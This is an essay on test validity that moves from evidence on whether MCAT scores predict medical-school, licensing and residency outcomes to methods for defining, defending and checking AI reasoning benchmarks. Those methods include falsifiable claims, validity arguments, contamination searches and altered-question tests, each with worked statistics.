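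The first systematic summary of this research was *Validity of the MCAT in predicting performance in the first two years* (1984). Most of its data came from a programme that the AAMC ran with 30 medical schools. MCAT scores predicted first- and second-year grades and results on Part I of the National Board examination, and adding them to college grades improved the predictions. The highest correlations tended to be for Biology, Chemistry and the problem-solving part, which the summary calls "Science Problems". The reading and quantitative scores had lower correlations, although reading seemed the most likely to remain predictive as students advanced.

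This pattern fits a test of science knowledge at least as well as a test of problem solving. Scores on the problems predicted success in the science-heavy early years, as scores on the knowledge tests did. If the problems had measured a skill that physicians need with patients, we would expect their advantage to grow later in medical school, but the reading score kept its predictive power best.

Markert (1986), in *Predicting Residency Performance with the New Medical College Admission Test*, followed three classes from one medical school into residency. Supervisors rated 67 residents on a scale with 5 criteria and another 102 on a scale with 18. Neither set of ratings correlated significantly with MCAT scores, and Markert concluded that the test predicts less and less as students move through and beyond medical school. The samples were too small to rule out a weak relationship, because a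 correlation must reach about .24 with 67 people, or about .19 with 102, to be significant at the 5% level.

A much longer study, of 36 entering classes at Jefferson Medical College, covered successive versions of the MCAT and compared scores with later results on the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The USMLE has three steps. Step 1 covers basic science and Step 2 covers clinical knowledge. *Do MCAT scores predict USMLE scores?* (Gauer, Wolff and Jackson, 2016) reports that in the Jefferson study, prediction of Step 1 and Step 3 stayed stable across versions, while prediction of Step 2 weakened with each new version. Inside Higher Ed reported that the correlations with residents' clinical competence were "either nonsignificant or practically negligible". These results are particularly awkward for the 1977 revision, which aimed to predict clinical ability better.

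Bills and colleagues studied 153 graduates of Vanderbilt University's combined MD–PhD programme, which trains physicians who also do research. They analysed each version of the MCAT separately, and the table gives their results for the 65 who took the 1977 version. The second column shows the change in each outcome associated with one extra MCAT point, for students with equal college grades. The p value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no relationship.

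| Outcome | Change per MCAT point | p for MCAT | p for college grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical grade average | .003 | .66 | .003 |
| Clinical grade average | .004 | .65 | .01 |
| Graduate school grade average | −.001 | .91 | .06 |
| USMLE Step 1 | .74 | .25 | .84 |
| USMLE Step 2 | 1.36 | .04 | .51 |
| USMLE Step 3 | 1.01 | .11 | .56 |
| Research publications | −.25 | .02 | .16 |

Bills and colleagues write that MCAT scores had a nearly significant association with graduate school grades, but the coefficient they quote (.25) is the one their table gives for college grades. MCAT scores had no relationship with whether a graduate's first permanent post was in academic medicine or research (p = .93).

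Only the Step 2 result is encouraging. Students who scored one standard deviation (4.6 points) higher on the MCAT scored about 6.3 points higher on Step 2, roughly a third of a standard deviation. But Bills and colleagues checked eight outcomes. If those outcomes were independent and the MCAT predicted none of them, there would still be a 34% chance (1 − .95⁸) of at least one "significant" result. The other significant result is in the wrong direction, since students with higher MCAT scores published less. Bills and colleagues also used only the composite score, so even a firm relationship with Step 2 could have come from the biology or reading items.

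### Range restriction

All these studies covered only admitted students, so range restriction will have lowered their correlations. The effect can be large. *Selection and academic success of medical students in Hamburg, Germany* (Meyer, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019) examined an entrance test taken by 3,511 applicants, 794 of whom enrolled. Men scored about half a standard deviation higher than women among all test takers, but the gap disappeared among those admitted.

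A standard formula estimates what the correlation would have been among all applicants:

r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among admitted students, u is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those admitted, and r′ is the estimate. Suppose that r is .30 and u is 1.5. The numerator is .30 × 1.5 = .45. Under the root, r² is .09 and u² − 1 is 1.25, which gives 1 + (.09 × 1.25) = 1.1125. The square root is about 1.055, so r′ is .45 / 1.055, or about .43.

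The formula assumes that the relationship follows a straight line, that results scatter equally widely around the line at every score, and that schools selected on the test score itself. Schools also consider grades and interviews, which more complex formulas take into account. The formula can also be inaccurate for small samples. For the children whose foot size predicted their reading, the correlation was .90 among all five and .50 among the middle three. Foot size varied 1.58 times as much in the full group, so the formula raises the .50 to .67, still well below .90.

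Range restriction is a fair defence of modest correlations such as .30, but it helps much less with negligible ones. With u at 1.5, correction raises a correlation of .10 only to .15, so it would not turn the residency results into good predictions unless admitted students were far more alike than in this example. Range restriction may account for some of the decline at Jefferson, if later classes were more uniform than earlier ones.

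### From prediction to problem solving

Correcting a correlation does not identify the ability behind it. Suppose that a problem-solving score correlates .40 with first-year grades, and that a reliable test of science knowledge correlates .50 with those grades and .80 with the problem-solving score. If knowledge were the only reason the problem-solving score predicted grades, the expected correlation would be .80 × .50 = .40, which matches the observed one. The problem-solving score would then not predict grades among students with equal knowledge. If the observed correlation were .55 instead, something besides knowledge must have contributed, but it might have been effort or skill at taking tests.

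Knowledge, rather than reasoning, may plausibly explain why the MCAT predicts medical school grades. Meyer and colleagues compared it with the United Kingdom Clinical Aptitude Test, which emphasizes cognitive aptitude more and knowledge less. The British test correlated only .15 with results at medical school, while an analysis combining several studies of the MCAT version introduced in 1991 found a correlation of .39. Meyer and colleagues suggest that almost everyone who gets into medical school is clever enough, so differences in motivation and conscientiousness matter more, and a knowledge test reflects these because preparing for it takes sustained work. The comparison is loose because the tests differ in other ways and the studies used different outcomes. But if Meyer and colleagues are right, a test could predict medical school grades well because it does not concentrate on reasoning.

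Defenders of the MCAT can reply that an admissions test only needs to predict who will pass the course. A school with more applicants than places has to choose somehow, and such a prediction is useful whatever the test measures. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks schools should have ignored the 1977 scores, and the 1984 summary supports it for the first two years.

But the reply does not justify the name of the score. Because of the name, committees expect high scorers to work well with patients, which the scores predicted least well. Applicants will also prepare differently if they are told the test measures reasoning rather than knowledge of facts. And predicting later examination scores does not show that a test can predict anything else. Gauer and colleagues suggest that MCAT and licensing scores may correlate because both reflect "simple test-taking ability".

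### The revisions of 1991 and 2015

The AAMC dropped the separate problem-solving score in 1991. The new version had sections called Biological Sciences, Physical Sciences and Verbal Reasoning, plus a writing sample. Gauer and colleagues studied 1,065 University of Minnesota students who took this version and found that total scores correlated .39 with Step 1 and .31 with Step 2. Biological Sciences was the best predictor of both. Verbal Reasoning, the only section with reasoning in its name, added least to the prediction of Step 1 but predicted Step 2 slightly better than Physical Sciences did.

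Claims about reasoning returned in force with the 2015 revision. The AAMC had learned that admissions committees wanted to know how well applicants could use what they had learned, much the same request that the planners heard in 1973. In the AAMC's *Testing Academic Competencies with the 2015 MCAT Exam* (2014), a guide for admissions officers, it promised a test of "how well they use what they know" and named four "scientific reasoning skills":

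- knowledge of scientific concepts and principles
- scientific reasoning and problem solving
- reasoning about the design and execution of research
- data-based and statistical reasoning

Knowledge of concepts is an odd thing to list as a reasoning skill, because an item that tests only that knowledge may require little more than recall.

The AAMC prepared far more thoroughly than it had in the 1970s. It collected more than 2,700 survey responses from medical schools and colleges, and consulted people at more than 90 events. This content evidence gives good grounds for thinking that the test covers what teachers consider important. The AAMC also tried out questions on test takers in 2013 and 2014, and compared their scores with their college subjects and the courses they had taken. It concluded that the questions measured academic preparation and not factors that would unfairly separate groups.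 This was reasonable to check, but a link between scores and courses taken is evidence about preparation and doesn't show how much reasoning the questions require. Students who commented on draft passages discussed the topics, how the material compared with their courses, and whether anything was distracting. The AAMC would have had response-process evidence if the students had instead explained how they reached their answers.

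The AAMC ran an MCAT validity programme from 2014 to 2023. In the AAMC's *Research to Evaluate the Fairness, Use, and Predictive Validity of the MCAT* (2020), Busche and colleagues reported on 955 students at 16 medical schools. They corrected for range restriction in both MCAT scores and college grades and took the median across schools.

| Predictor | Median correlation with first-year performance | Share of variation explained |
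|---|---|---|
| College grades | .52 | 27% |
| MCAT total score | .57 | 32% |
| Both together | .65 | 42% |

The MCAT therefore added about 15 percentage points to what college grades explained, which is strong incremental validity. These correlations cannot be compared with the Minnesota ones, which are uncorrected and concern licensing examinations.

Busche and colleagues also wrote that the new test requires more scientific reasoning skills than the old one. Their study could not support that statement, because it tested only whether total scores predicted performance and whether they did so equally well for different groups of students. The rest of the programme had similar aims. Hanson, Busche and colleagues (2022), in *The Validity of MCAT Scores in Predicting Students' Performance and Progress*, extended the work to clinical placements and licensing examinations. The AAMC's *MCAT Validity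 Research Summary* (2020) describes the correlations with both as large and interprets them as signs of readiness to acquire knowledge and later to apply it.

The research questions listed in the AAMC's *MCAT Validity Research* concern fairness, the use of scores in admissions, and prediction. One of them, which bears more directly on what a score means, is whether the new section on psychology and sociology correlates better than the other sections with performance in related medical courses. If it does, that would be convergent and discriminant evidence that the section measures something particular to those subjects. The list includes no similar question about the four reasoning skills. Applicants receive a score for each section but not for these skills, so a medical school could not study this from its own records either.

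## Stating what a reasoning benchmark is supposed to measure

In 1973 ACT's planners at least wrote down what they meant by problem solving, so a reader can see which steps a multiple-choice test leaves out. A benchmark developer should likewise write down what they mean by reasoning before looking at any evidence. In *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for people who test health professionals, Cook and Hatala (2016) compare this step to stating a hypothesis before an experiment. They also warn that "validated" means only that someone has collected evidence, which may have been unfavourable.

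### Writing a claim that could turn out false

A hypothetical benchmark might consist of 400 ordering puzzles. One reads, "Four talks, A, B, C and D, follow one another. A comes before B. C comes immediately after B. D is not last. Which talk is last?" A and B each come before another talk, and D is not last, so the answer is C.

Suppose that a model gets 90% of the puzzles right and the developer announces that it can reason. Nobody could show that this is wrong. If the model then failed at chess problems or tax law, the developer could reply that those need a different kind of reasoning. A more useful claim has these parts:

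| Part of the claim | Wording for the puzzle benchmark |
|---|---|
| Kind of reasoning | Deduction, meaning finding what must be true if the stated conditions are true |
| Scope | Puzzles in English with four to eight things to put in order and one correct answer |
| Exclusions | Inferring a rule from examples, planning, knowledge of the world, repeating a memorized answer |
| Models | Five named models, in the versions available on a stated date |
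| Conditions | No code or web search, one attempt, at most 10,000 words of working per puzzle |
| What would refute it | A drop of more than five percentage points on newly written puzzles, or on the same puzzles with the conditions in a different order |

A benchmark should state which kind of reasoning it measures, because the word covers several. Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning includes inductive tasks such as continuing a number sequence, deductive tasks such as syllogisms, and planning tasks. On that account, a "reasoning" score should be a weighted average over tests of all these kinds, and a test of only one kind should be named after it. Otherwise, people who hear that a model reasons well will expect it to do what a person who reasons well can do.

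When people cannot agree on how to define an ability, it helps to say what the ability is not. Bean and colleagues suggest doing this, for example by saying that repeating memorized answers is not reasoning.

The test conditions can change a score more than the choice of model does. Suppose a model solves each puzzle on 40% of its tries, and the tries are independent. With one attempt per puzzle, it scores 40%. If it gets five attempts and credit for any right answer, it misses a puzzle only when all five fail, which has a probability of .6⁵ = .078, so it scores about 92%. The second score is useful only to someone who can recognize the right answer among the five. Letting the model run code can also turn a puzzle about ordering eight talks into a test of programming, because the model can write a short program to check all 40,320 possible orders.

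The developer also has to decide whether the claim is about how well models perform or how they rank. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe validation as a loop of stating an inference, listing the conditions it needs, collecting evidence for and against them, and narrowing the inference before starting again. Their example is ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. When other researchers rebuilt it with new photographs, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their order. The evidence therefore supported the claim that one model classifies images better than another much more firmly than it supported any particular accuracy figure. A claim about puzzles might also have to be narrowed to a ranking.

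Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes a good check on the wording that the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed in 1976. McDermott complained that programmers called parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed that the programs understood. He said they should use a name like "G0034" instead and see if they could still convince anyone of that. Similarly, if a reasoning benchmark were renamed G0034 and its results no longer made anyone think of reasoning, readers of the original results were relying on the name.

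### Reasoning defined by its results

"Finding what must be true" can mean arriving at the right answer or deriving it. Definitions in the field do not settle which. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) quotes a survey of language model research that defines reasoning as thinking logically and systematically but later allows for an informal kind that relies on intuition.

On a definition by result, a model reasons if it correctly answers new problems that require inference. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2025) holds a view of this type in *Language and Thought*. He counts a system as a general reasoner if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences across many of the subjects people reason about, and does so by more than memorization or something close to it. For example, he asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened toilet roll on a table with one leg an inch too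 short. It answered that the table would tilt and the roll would move towards the lower side. Rothschild argues that copying can't explain most answers like this, because there isn't enough text in the world to contain all such questions and their answers.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes a similar position in *The rise of reasoning machines* (Interconnects, 2025). Inventors first tried to fly with flapping wings, but aircraft fly without them. Lambert thinks that models can likewise reason without copying human reasoning, and that a model shows it can reason by solving real tasks. We also know very little about how our own brains reason, but we still say that people do. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what models can do than about how they do it.

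The best evidence of this kind comes from problems that nobody had solved, because a model could not have memorized their solutions. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Most benchmarks consist of much easier questions, though, and a model can answer those correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose that in 90% of the ordering puzzles the answer happens to be the talk that comes "immediately after" another. A model that always picks that talk will score 90% without deducing anything, and adding more puzzles will not expose it if the writers keep the same habit. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) makes the general point with legal questions. A high score fits "good at legal reasoning", "good at questions about a supplied text" and "good at recognizing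 patterns from familiar sources" equally well. These descriptions lead to the same predictions for every question in the test, but to different ones when a lawyer asks for a memo that needs current case law.

Rothschild or Lambert could answer that such puzzles never required inference, so the puzzles are at fault, not the definition. That is fair, but the developer would then have to show that the benchmark's problems do require inference, which is much harder than showing that they are new. The developer would need problems from several independent writers, covering the whole scope of the claim, and evidence that shortcuts do not solve them.

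Lambert also argues that individual failures cannot prove that a model lacks the ability, since people fail too. This is true of any single failure, but if every success counts for the claim and no failure counts against it, no result could show the claim to be false. The developer should therefore state in advance what failure rate would count against the claim.

### Reasoning defined by its process

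On the other view, a model reasons only if it derives the answer by valid steps. Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Position*, define reasoning as selecting and applying rules that turn earlier beliefs and current evidence into new beliefs. Each new belief must result from applying a rule exactly. In a simplified form of their notation,

Bₜ₊₁ = r(Bₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

where Bₜ is the belief after step t, Eₜ₊₁ is the evidence available at the next step and r is the rule. In the puzzle about the talks, the first belief is that A, B, C or D may be last. The rule "a talk with another after it is not last" removes A and then B. The condition about D removes D, and only C is left. A model that guessed C would give the same answer without any of these steps. Lawrence and Maasch call a system that talks like a reasoner but lacks the process a "reasoning zombie", after the philosophers' zombie that behaves like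 a conscious being and feels nothing.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning as a search. The system chooses each step in light of the previous one and stops when it has found what it was looking for, so harder problems take more steps. They separate this from memorization and from what they call comprehension, which is answering by learned association. They illustrate the difference with items from three existing benchmarks:

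- An item from MMLU, a large set of examination questions, asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Anyone who has learned the term "appeal to ignorance" can answer, and nobody else can work it out.
- An item from CommonsenseQA asks where Sammy might go to be where the people are. The phrase "populated areas" is so closely associated with "people" that no chain of steps is needed.
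- An item from LogiQA describes a programme that helped some young children at school, concludes that it would help all children, and asks which option shows the flaw. The reader has to work out how each option would affect the argument.

These are judgments about the kind of thinking the items call for. But a model trained on the third item could answer it from memory, as Nwadike and colleagues' discussion of contamination implies.

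The main argument for a process definition is that it gives a reason to trust answers nobody has checked. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that you want "the right answer for the right reason" so that you can trust these systems. Lawrence and Maasch add that a benchmark covers a limited number of cases, so good results are least reassuring when conditions change, events are rare or someone is trying to fool the system. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University also distinguishes reasoning from success. Kambhampati accepts that current models get impressive results, but has a working hypothesis that they do "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

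The most serious difficulty is that researchers can rarely observe the process. They can read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, but that text may not match the computation that produced the answer. Grading the text is also expensive. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a complex problem has an enormous number of valid solution paths, and that most research still relies on final answers because of cost and robustness.

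Lawrence and Maasch's definition also handles some cases poorly. It requires exact rule application, so it may exclude a doctor who recognizes a disease at a glance. But it is also very loose, since they accept that a system could choose its rules at random and still reason validly. Read literally, the definition even seems to cover a table that pairs every known question with a stored answer, because looking up an entry is a rule that a computer applies exactly. A developer who adopts a process definition therefore has to list the rules that count, such as the laws of deduction, and then find response-process evidence that the model applied those rules and that its answers depended on them.

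Lawrence and Maasch ask researchers to define reasoning and to justify their tests by that definition, but they do not insist on their own. They concede that a reasoning zombie is good enough for some purposes.

Both sides agree that reciting a memorized answer is not reasoning. They disagree about a model that keeps solving new and varied problems by an unknown process. Rothschild's definition would count it as a reasoner, while Lawrence and Maasch would want to see the process first. The disagreement matters far more when nobody can check the answers than when someone can check every one, as with a mathematical proof. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google told Quanta Magazine that a system should apply an algorithm reliably "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". A developer who has only final answers can follow that advice by writing that a model "solves new ordering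 puzzles of this kind" instead of saying it "deduces" the answers.

### A validity argument in four links

Once the claim is written, the developer can build a validity argument of the kind Kane proposed. Suppose a conference organizer wants to let the model draw up timetables that nobody checks. The argument has four links, each with at least one rival explanation.

| Link | Inference for the puzzle benchmark | Rival explanation | Evidence that would help |
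|---|---|---|---|
| From the observed score to the score on all such items | 90% on these 400 puzzles means about 90% on all puzzles within the scope | The model saw some of the 400 in training | Scores on unpublished puzzles |
| From that score to the ability | The model scores 90% because it can deduce | It picks the talk that comes "immediately after" another | Puzzles in which that talk is the wrong answer |
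| From the ability to unfamiliar tasks | It will also deduce well from a contract or a set of rules | It has practised so many ordering puzzles that it can handle only that format | Deductive tasks in other formats |
| From those tasks to the decision | The organizer can use its timetables unchecked | Timetables in the trial were good because staff corrected them | A trial that records the timetables before correction |

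Chance also affects the first link. With 400 puzzles, the standard error of a score of 90% is √(.9 × .1 / 400) = .015, so a 95% interval runs from about 87% to 93%. With 40 puzzles, it would run from about 81% to 99%. These intervals assume that the puzzles are a random sample of the kind, and they do not account for contamination.

In the third link, the rival explanation can hold even if the model has seen none of the test puzzles. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three GSM8K-style questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first may need real reasoning to solve its next question, while the second may use something more like muscle memory.

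The fourth link can fail even if the first three hold. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and treating the cancers it finds often does not help the patient. Similarly, a model might deduce very well and still be a poor choice for making timetables if its rare mistakes have serious consequences.

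Kane wrote that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) shows why this matters. It reports an audit of a capability scale built from AI benchmark scores, in which the researchers named each inference and its main test in advance. The first inference, from scores to the capability they are supposed to reflect, failed. Six of the nine testable anchors (the measures that hold the scale together) behaved differently for models released in different years. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between older and newer models. A later inference, to capability outside the tests, passed because estimated capability tracked two external criteria and rose with release date, with a rank correlation of .88 across 757 models. The external criteria are the better evidence, since newer models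 have also had more opportunity to train on old test questions.

An argument can also fail between two links that each have good evidence. Reynolds imagines one study of a bare model answering questions and another of a product that adds document search and human review. Both studies may be sound, but they test different systems, so the second does not continue the argument from the first. Reynolds recommends checking that neighbouring links concern the same system, population, conditions, outcome and period. Sellers of legal research tools once advertised them as free of hallucinations, meaning invented content, because the tools drew on retrieved documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The conference organizer has a similar problem if the puzzle scores come from a model without tools and the timetables will come from a product with access to calendars.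 It may be simpler to test the product on real timetables, which would remove the puzzle score from the argument.

### How 445 benchmarks were defined and defended

Bean and colleagues give the best picture of what developers do. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened these and kept 522, and 29 experts then read those papers and kept 445. To check the screening, the researchers sorted 50 of the 2,189 by hand. The model had kept eight of the nine papers they would have kept, and two they would not have.

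One expert answered a set of questions about each paper, and a second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Meant to measure reasoning | 18.5% |
| Defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Used a contested definition (of those with one) | 47.8% |
| Measured an ability made up of several parts | 61.2% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
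| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Some of these figures are much less reliable than they look. Reviewers of the sample of 46 papers gave the same answer 68.1% of the time on average, but they agreed far less on the questions that matter most here. They agreed on whether a paper defined what it measured for 53.7% of papers. Two people choosing at random between yes and no would agree on 50%, so agreement beyond chance was (.537 − .5) / (1 − .5) = .07. It was .32 on whether a definition was contested and .31 on whether a paper assessed its benchmark's validity. The paper's appendix also lists 225 contested definitions and 203 agreed ones, which would make 52.6% contested instead of 47.8%, so the evidence only supports saying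 that about half were contested.

The 53.4% figure also uses a loose standard, because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The share of papers with evidence about how models reach their answers, or about correlations with other measures, is probably much smaller.

Reviewers agreed closely that authors keep to their own definitions, judging the claims consistent with the definition's scope in 435 papers and inconsistent in only 18. This is less reassuring if the definition is vague, since almost any claim fits a loose enough definition of reasoning.

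Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a short checklist.

| Recommendation | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Give a precise definition, state what it leaves out and measure its parts separately |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for other skills the task needs, such as following a required answer format |
| Build a representative dataset | Sample from the whole range of tasks, check the items and include reworded versions |
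| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Say what comes from older tests and compare results on the old and new versions |
| Prepare for contamination | Test for it and keep some items unpublished |
| Use statistics to compare models | Report the number of items and the uncertainty of every main score |
| Analyse errors | Find the common failures and check whether something other than the ability causes them |
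| Justify construct validity | Explain how the tasks and scoring follow from the definition, and discuss the limitations |

The third recommendation applies to many reasoning benchmarks that borrow examination questions. AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

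Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist, and they suggest that developers publish the completed checklist with a reason for each item they skipped. The checklist is a good guide to design and reporting, and most of it concerns the first two links of the validity argument. It has no item for stating beforehand what result would make developers withdraw the claim.

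The review's automated screening may also have wrongly excluded some papers, and most papers had only one main reviewer. The review covers only what researchers wrote when they introduced their benchmarks, so it cannot show how often others later claim more for the scores than the developers did. For example, a company may present its score as proof of reasoning even though the developer carefully described the test as one of school mathematics.

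## Checking whether the questions can be answered without reasoning

Suppose a developer has written 200 multiple-choice medical questions, each with four options, and claims that they measure clinical reasoning. A model gets 184 of them right, or 92%. One question reads, "A patient is allergic to penicillin. Which of these antibiotics should the doctor avoid?" The options are azithromycin, amoxicillin, doxycycline and ciprofloxacin. The answer is amoxicillin, because it is a type of penicillin. Before concluding that the model reasoned, the developer has to find out whether it could have scored 184 without reasoning.

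### Expert review and wrong answer keys

The developer can start by asking several doctors to list the steps that each question requires. The penicillin question requires two steps, remembering that amoxicillin is a penicillin and concluding that this patient should not have it. A question about which family amoxicillin belongs to requires only the first step, so the developer should drop it from a reasoning test. This review addresses the possibility that the questions require only recall of facts.

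Expert review cannot show how a particular test taker reaches an answer. A doctor who has treated hundreds of allergic patients will remember the answer to the penicillin question without working anything out, and a model trained on medical textbooks may do the same. Experts also overlook shortcuts they don't need. Someone who knows nothing about antibiotics could choose amoxicillin because it ends like "penicillin". At least one reviewer should therefore try to answer the questions correctly without using any medical knowledge.

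The reviewers should also answer the questions without seeing the answer key. Some answers in the key will be wrong, as they were in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written by experts. If the key is wrong on 10 of the 200 questions, a doctor who answers every question correctly will score only 190. These errors can also reveal memorization. A model that gives the key's wrong answer to 8 of those 10 questions was probably exposed to the key, unless it shares a misconception with the person who wrote the questions.

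Comparing the answers of several models is an easy way to find answer keys that may be wrong. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with questions that a program had generated from templates. They reviewed ten questions per template by hand, then looked again at any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. But models can agree on a wrong answer. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different families made identical errors on the hardest questions. A developer therefore has reason to check a key that several models contradict, but not to change it on that evidence alone.

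### Hiding the question

To test whether the wording gives away the answers, the developer can show the model the four options without the question. A model that guessed would get about 50 of the 200 right, give or take 6. Suppose the model gets 90. If it can identify k answers from the options alone and guesses the rest, then k + (200 − k)/4 = 90, which makes k about 53. The right answers to those 53 questions may be longer or more carefully worded than the wrong ones, and the developer should rewrite them.

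A model might also do well with only the options because it saw the questions in training and recognizes the options. A low score doesn't rule out shortcuts that depend on seeing the question, such as noticing the matching endings of "penicillin" and "amoxicillin". Even when a shortcut exists, the model may not use it when it has the full question. If a question comes with a passage, the developer can withhold the passage instead, which would have shown that ACT's question about salt on icy pavement could be answered without it.

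Questions with only two possible answers need a different baseline. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) describes a test in which seven models had to decide whether a set of logical conditions was satisfiable, meaning that some combination of true and false values would meet all of them. The models could score deceptively well by answering "satisfiable" too often, so the test also required them to support that answer with a combination that worked, which a computer can check. This removed the benefit of guessing "satisfiable", but models still didn't have to prove an answer of "unsatisfiable".

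### Testing the facts separately

A wrong answer to the penicillin question may mean that the model cannot reason about allergies, or only that it doesn't know what amoxicillin is. The developer can find out which by asking separately about each fact a question requires. The results also help interpret right answers. Suppose the model knows all the necessary facts for 150 of the 200 questions and lacks at least one for the other 50.

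| Facts | Questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows all of them | 150 | 141 (94%) |
| Model lacks at least one | 50 | 43 (86%) |

If the 50 questions could be answered only by reasoning from those facts, the model would have to guess and would get 12 or 13 right. It got 43, so it must have another way of answering most of them. It may have memorized the answers or be using clues in the wording.

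The 141 correct answers are harder to interpret, because a model can know that amoxicillin is a penicillin and also remember the answer to the question. The developer could remove the need for medical knowledge by inventing the facts, for example by stating that a drug called Torvex is a velane and that the patient is allergic to velanes. A model that does well on questions about invented drugs can carry out the deduction, but this does not prove that it did so when the drug was amoxicillin.

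### Searching for contamination

When training data are public, researchers can search them for the test questions. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested models on invented languages. To check that the models had not seen these languages before, they searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. Only one string turned up, one to four times per collection and always in an unrelated context. They also checked whether simple statistics on which words follow which in those collections would predict the next piece of a correct translation. The statistics predicted it for only one of 12 versions of the prompt.

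Zimmerman and colleagues accept that such checks cannot prove that a model never saw the material. Most companies do not publish their training data, so nobody outside OpenAI can search what GPT-4o learned from. Exact searches miss translations and paraphrases, and a match does not prove that the model recalled the answer, since the text may have contained only the question.

Researchers without access to a model's training data can compare its scores on older and newer questions. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) does this with AIME, the American mathematics competition. People scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 questions were easier, but models scored lower, possibly because they had trained on the 2024 questions. This is only a hint, because the competition has just 30 questions a year, different people enter each time, and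 the 2025 questions may have covered topics on which models do worse.

### Altered questions and what a drop in score means

Altering a question is supposed to keep the reasoning the same while making a memorized answer useless. Suppose the developer replaces the correct option in all 200 medical questions with "None of the other answers". In the penicillin question, this option replaces amoxicillin and is correct because the other three drugs are not penicillins. The model's score falls from 184 to 160.

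| | Right when altered | Wrong when altered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in original form | 154 | 30 | 184 |
| Wrong in original form | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain this. It ignores the 164 questions on which the model was right both times or wrong both times, and looks only at the 36 that changed. If the alteration made no difference, each of these would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, so we would expect 18 losses and 18 gains. The statistic is the square of the difference between losses and gains, divided by their sum:

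(30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 576 / 36 = 16

A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. One of 16 or more would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests, so the drop is probably real.

The calculation uses only the number of changes in each direction, so it would give 16 whatever caused them. The model may have memorized "amoxicillin" and failed without it. But the altered question is also harder, because the model has to be sure that three drugs are safe, whereas in the original it only had to recognize one dangerous drug.

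Two controls would help separate these explanations. One is a harmless edit, such as rewording every question and reordering the options while keeping the correct answer. This makes the exact text harder to recognize but should not make the question more difficult. The other is to take a group of doctors who have seen neither form and give each form to half of them.

| Result | Likeliest explanation |
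|---|---|
| Harmless rewording alone also brings the model down to about 160 | The model relied on familiar wording |
| The model stays near 184 after rewording, and doctors lose about 12 percentage points on the altered form, as the model did | The alteration made the questions harder |
| The model stays near 184 after rewording, and doctors do equally well on both forms | The model relied on seeing the usual answer, or has a difficulty with "none" that people do not share |

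The developer could test the last possibility by making the same alteration to newly written questions. If the model loses 12 points on those too, memorization cannot explain that loss. Giving the model the original questions twice would also be worthwhile, since many models vary their answers from one attempt to the next.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made this alteration to 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark. A clinician checked them and confirmed that "None of the other answers" was now correct for 68. All six models they tested did worse on the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54 and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each gave between 18 and 25 fewer correct answers, though the paper's text and table disagree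 about the figure for each model.

The largest of these drops are far too large to be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1's is less certain, because Bedi and colleagues call it significant but do not say how many questions the model gained. If it lost 6 and gained none, McNemar's statistic is 36/6 = 6, which is significant, but if it lost 8 and gained 2, the statistic is 36/10 = 3.6, which is not. The endpoints of the published confidence intervals are also multiples of 1/74 rather than 1/68, so the intervals may come from a different version of the question set.

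Bedi and colleagues reasoned that a model that reasons should do equally well on both forms, because the clinical reasoning is unchanged. That assumes the altered questions are no harder, which they did not test, since they had neither a harmless edit for comparison nor doctors' scores on the two forms. Their results show that these models' MedQA scores would have been a poor guide to how they would do on slightly different questions, but not how much of the difference in scores was due to memorization.

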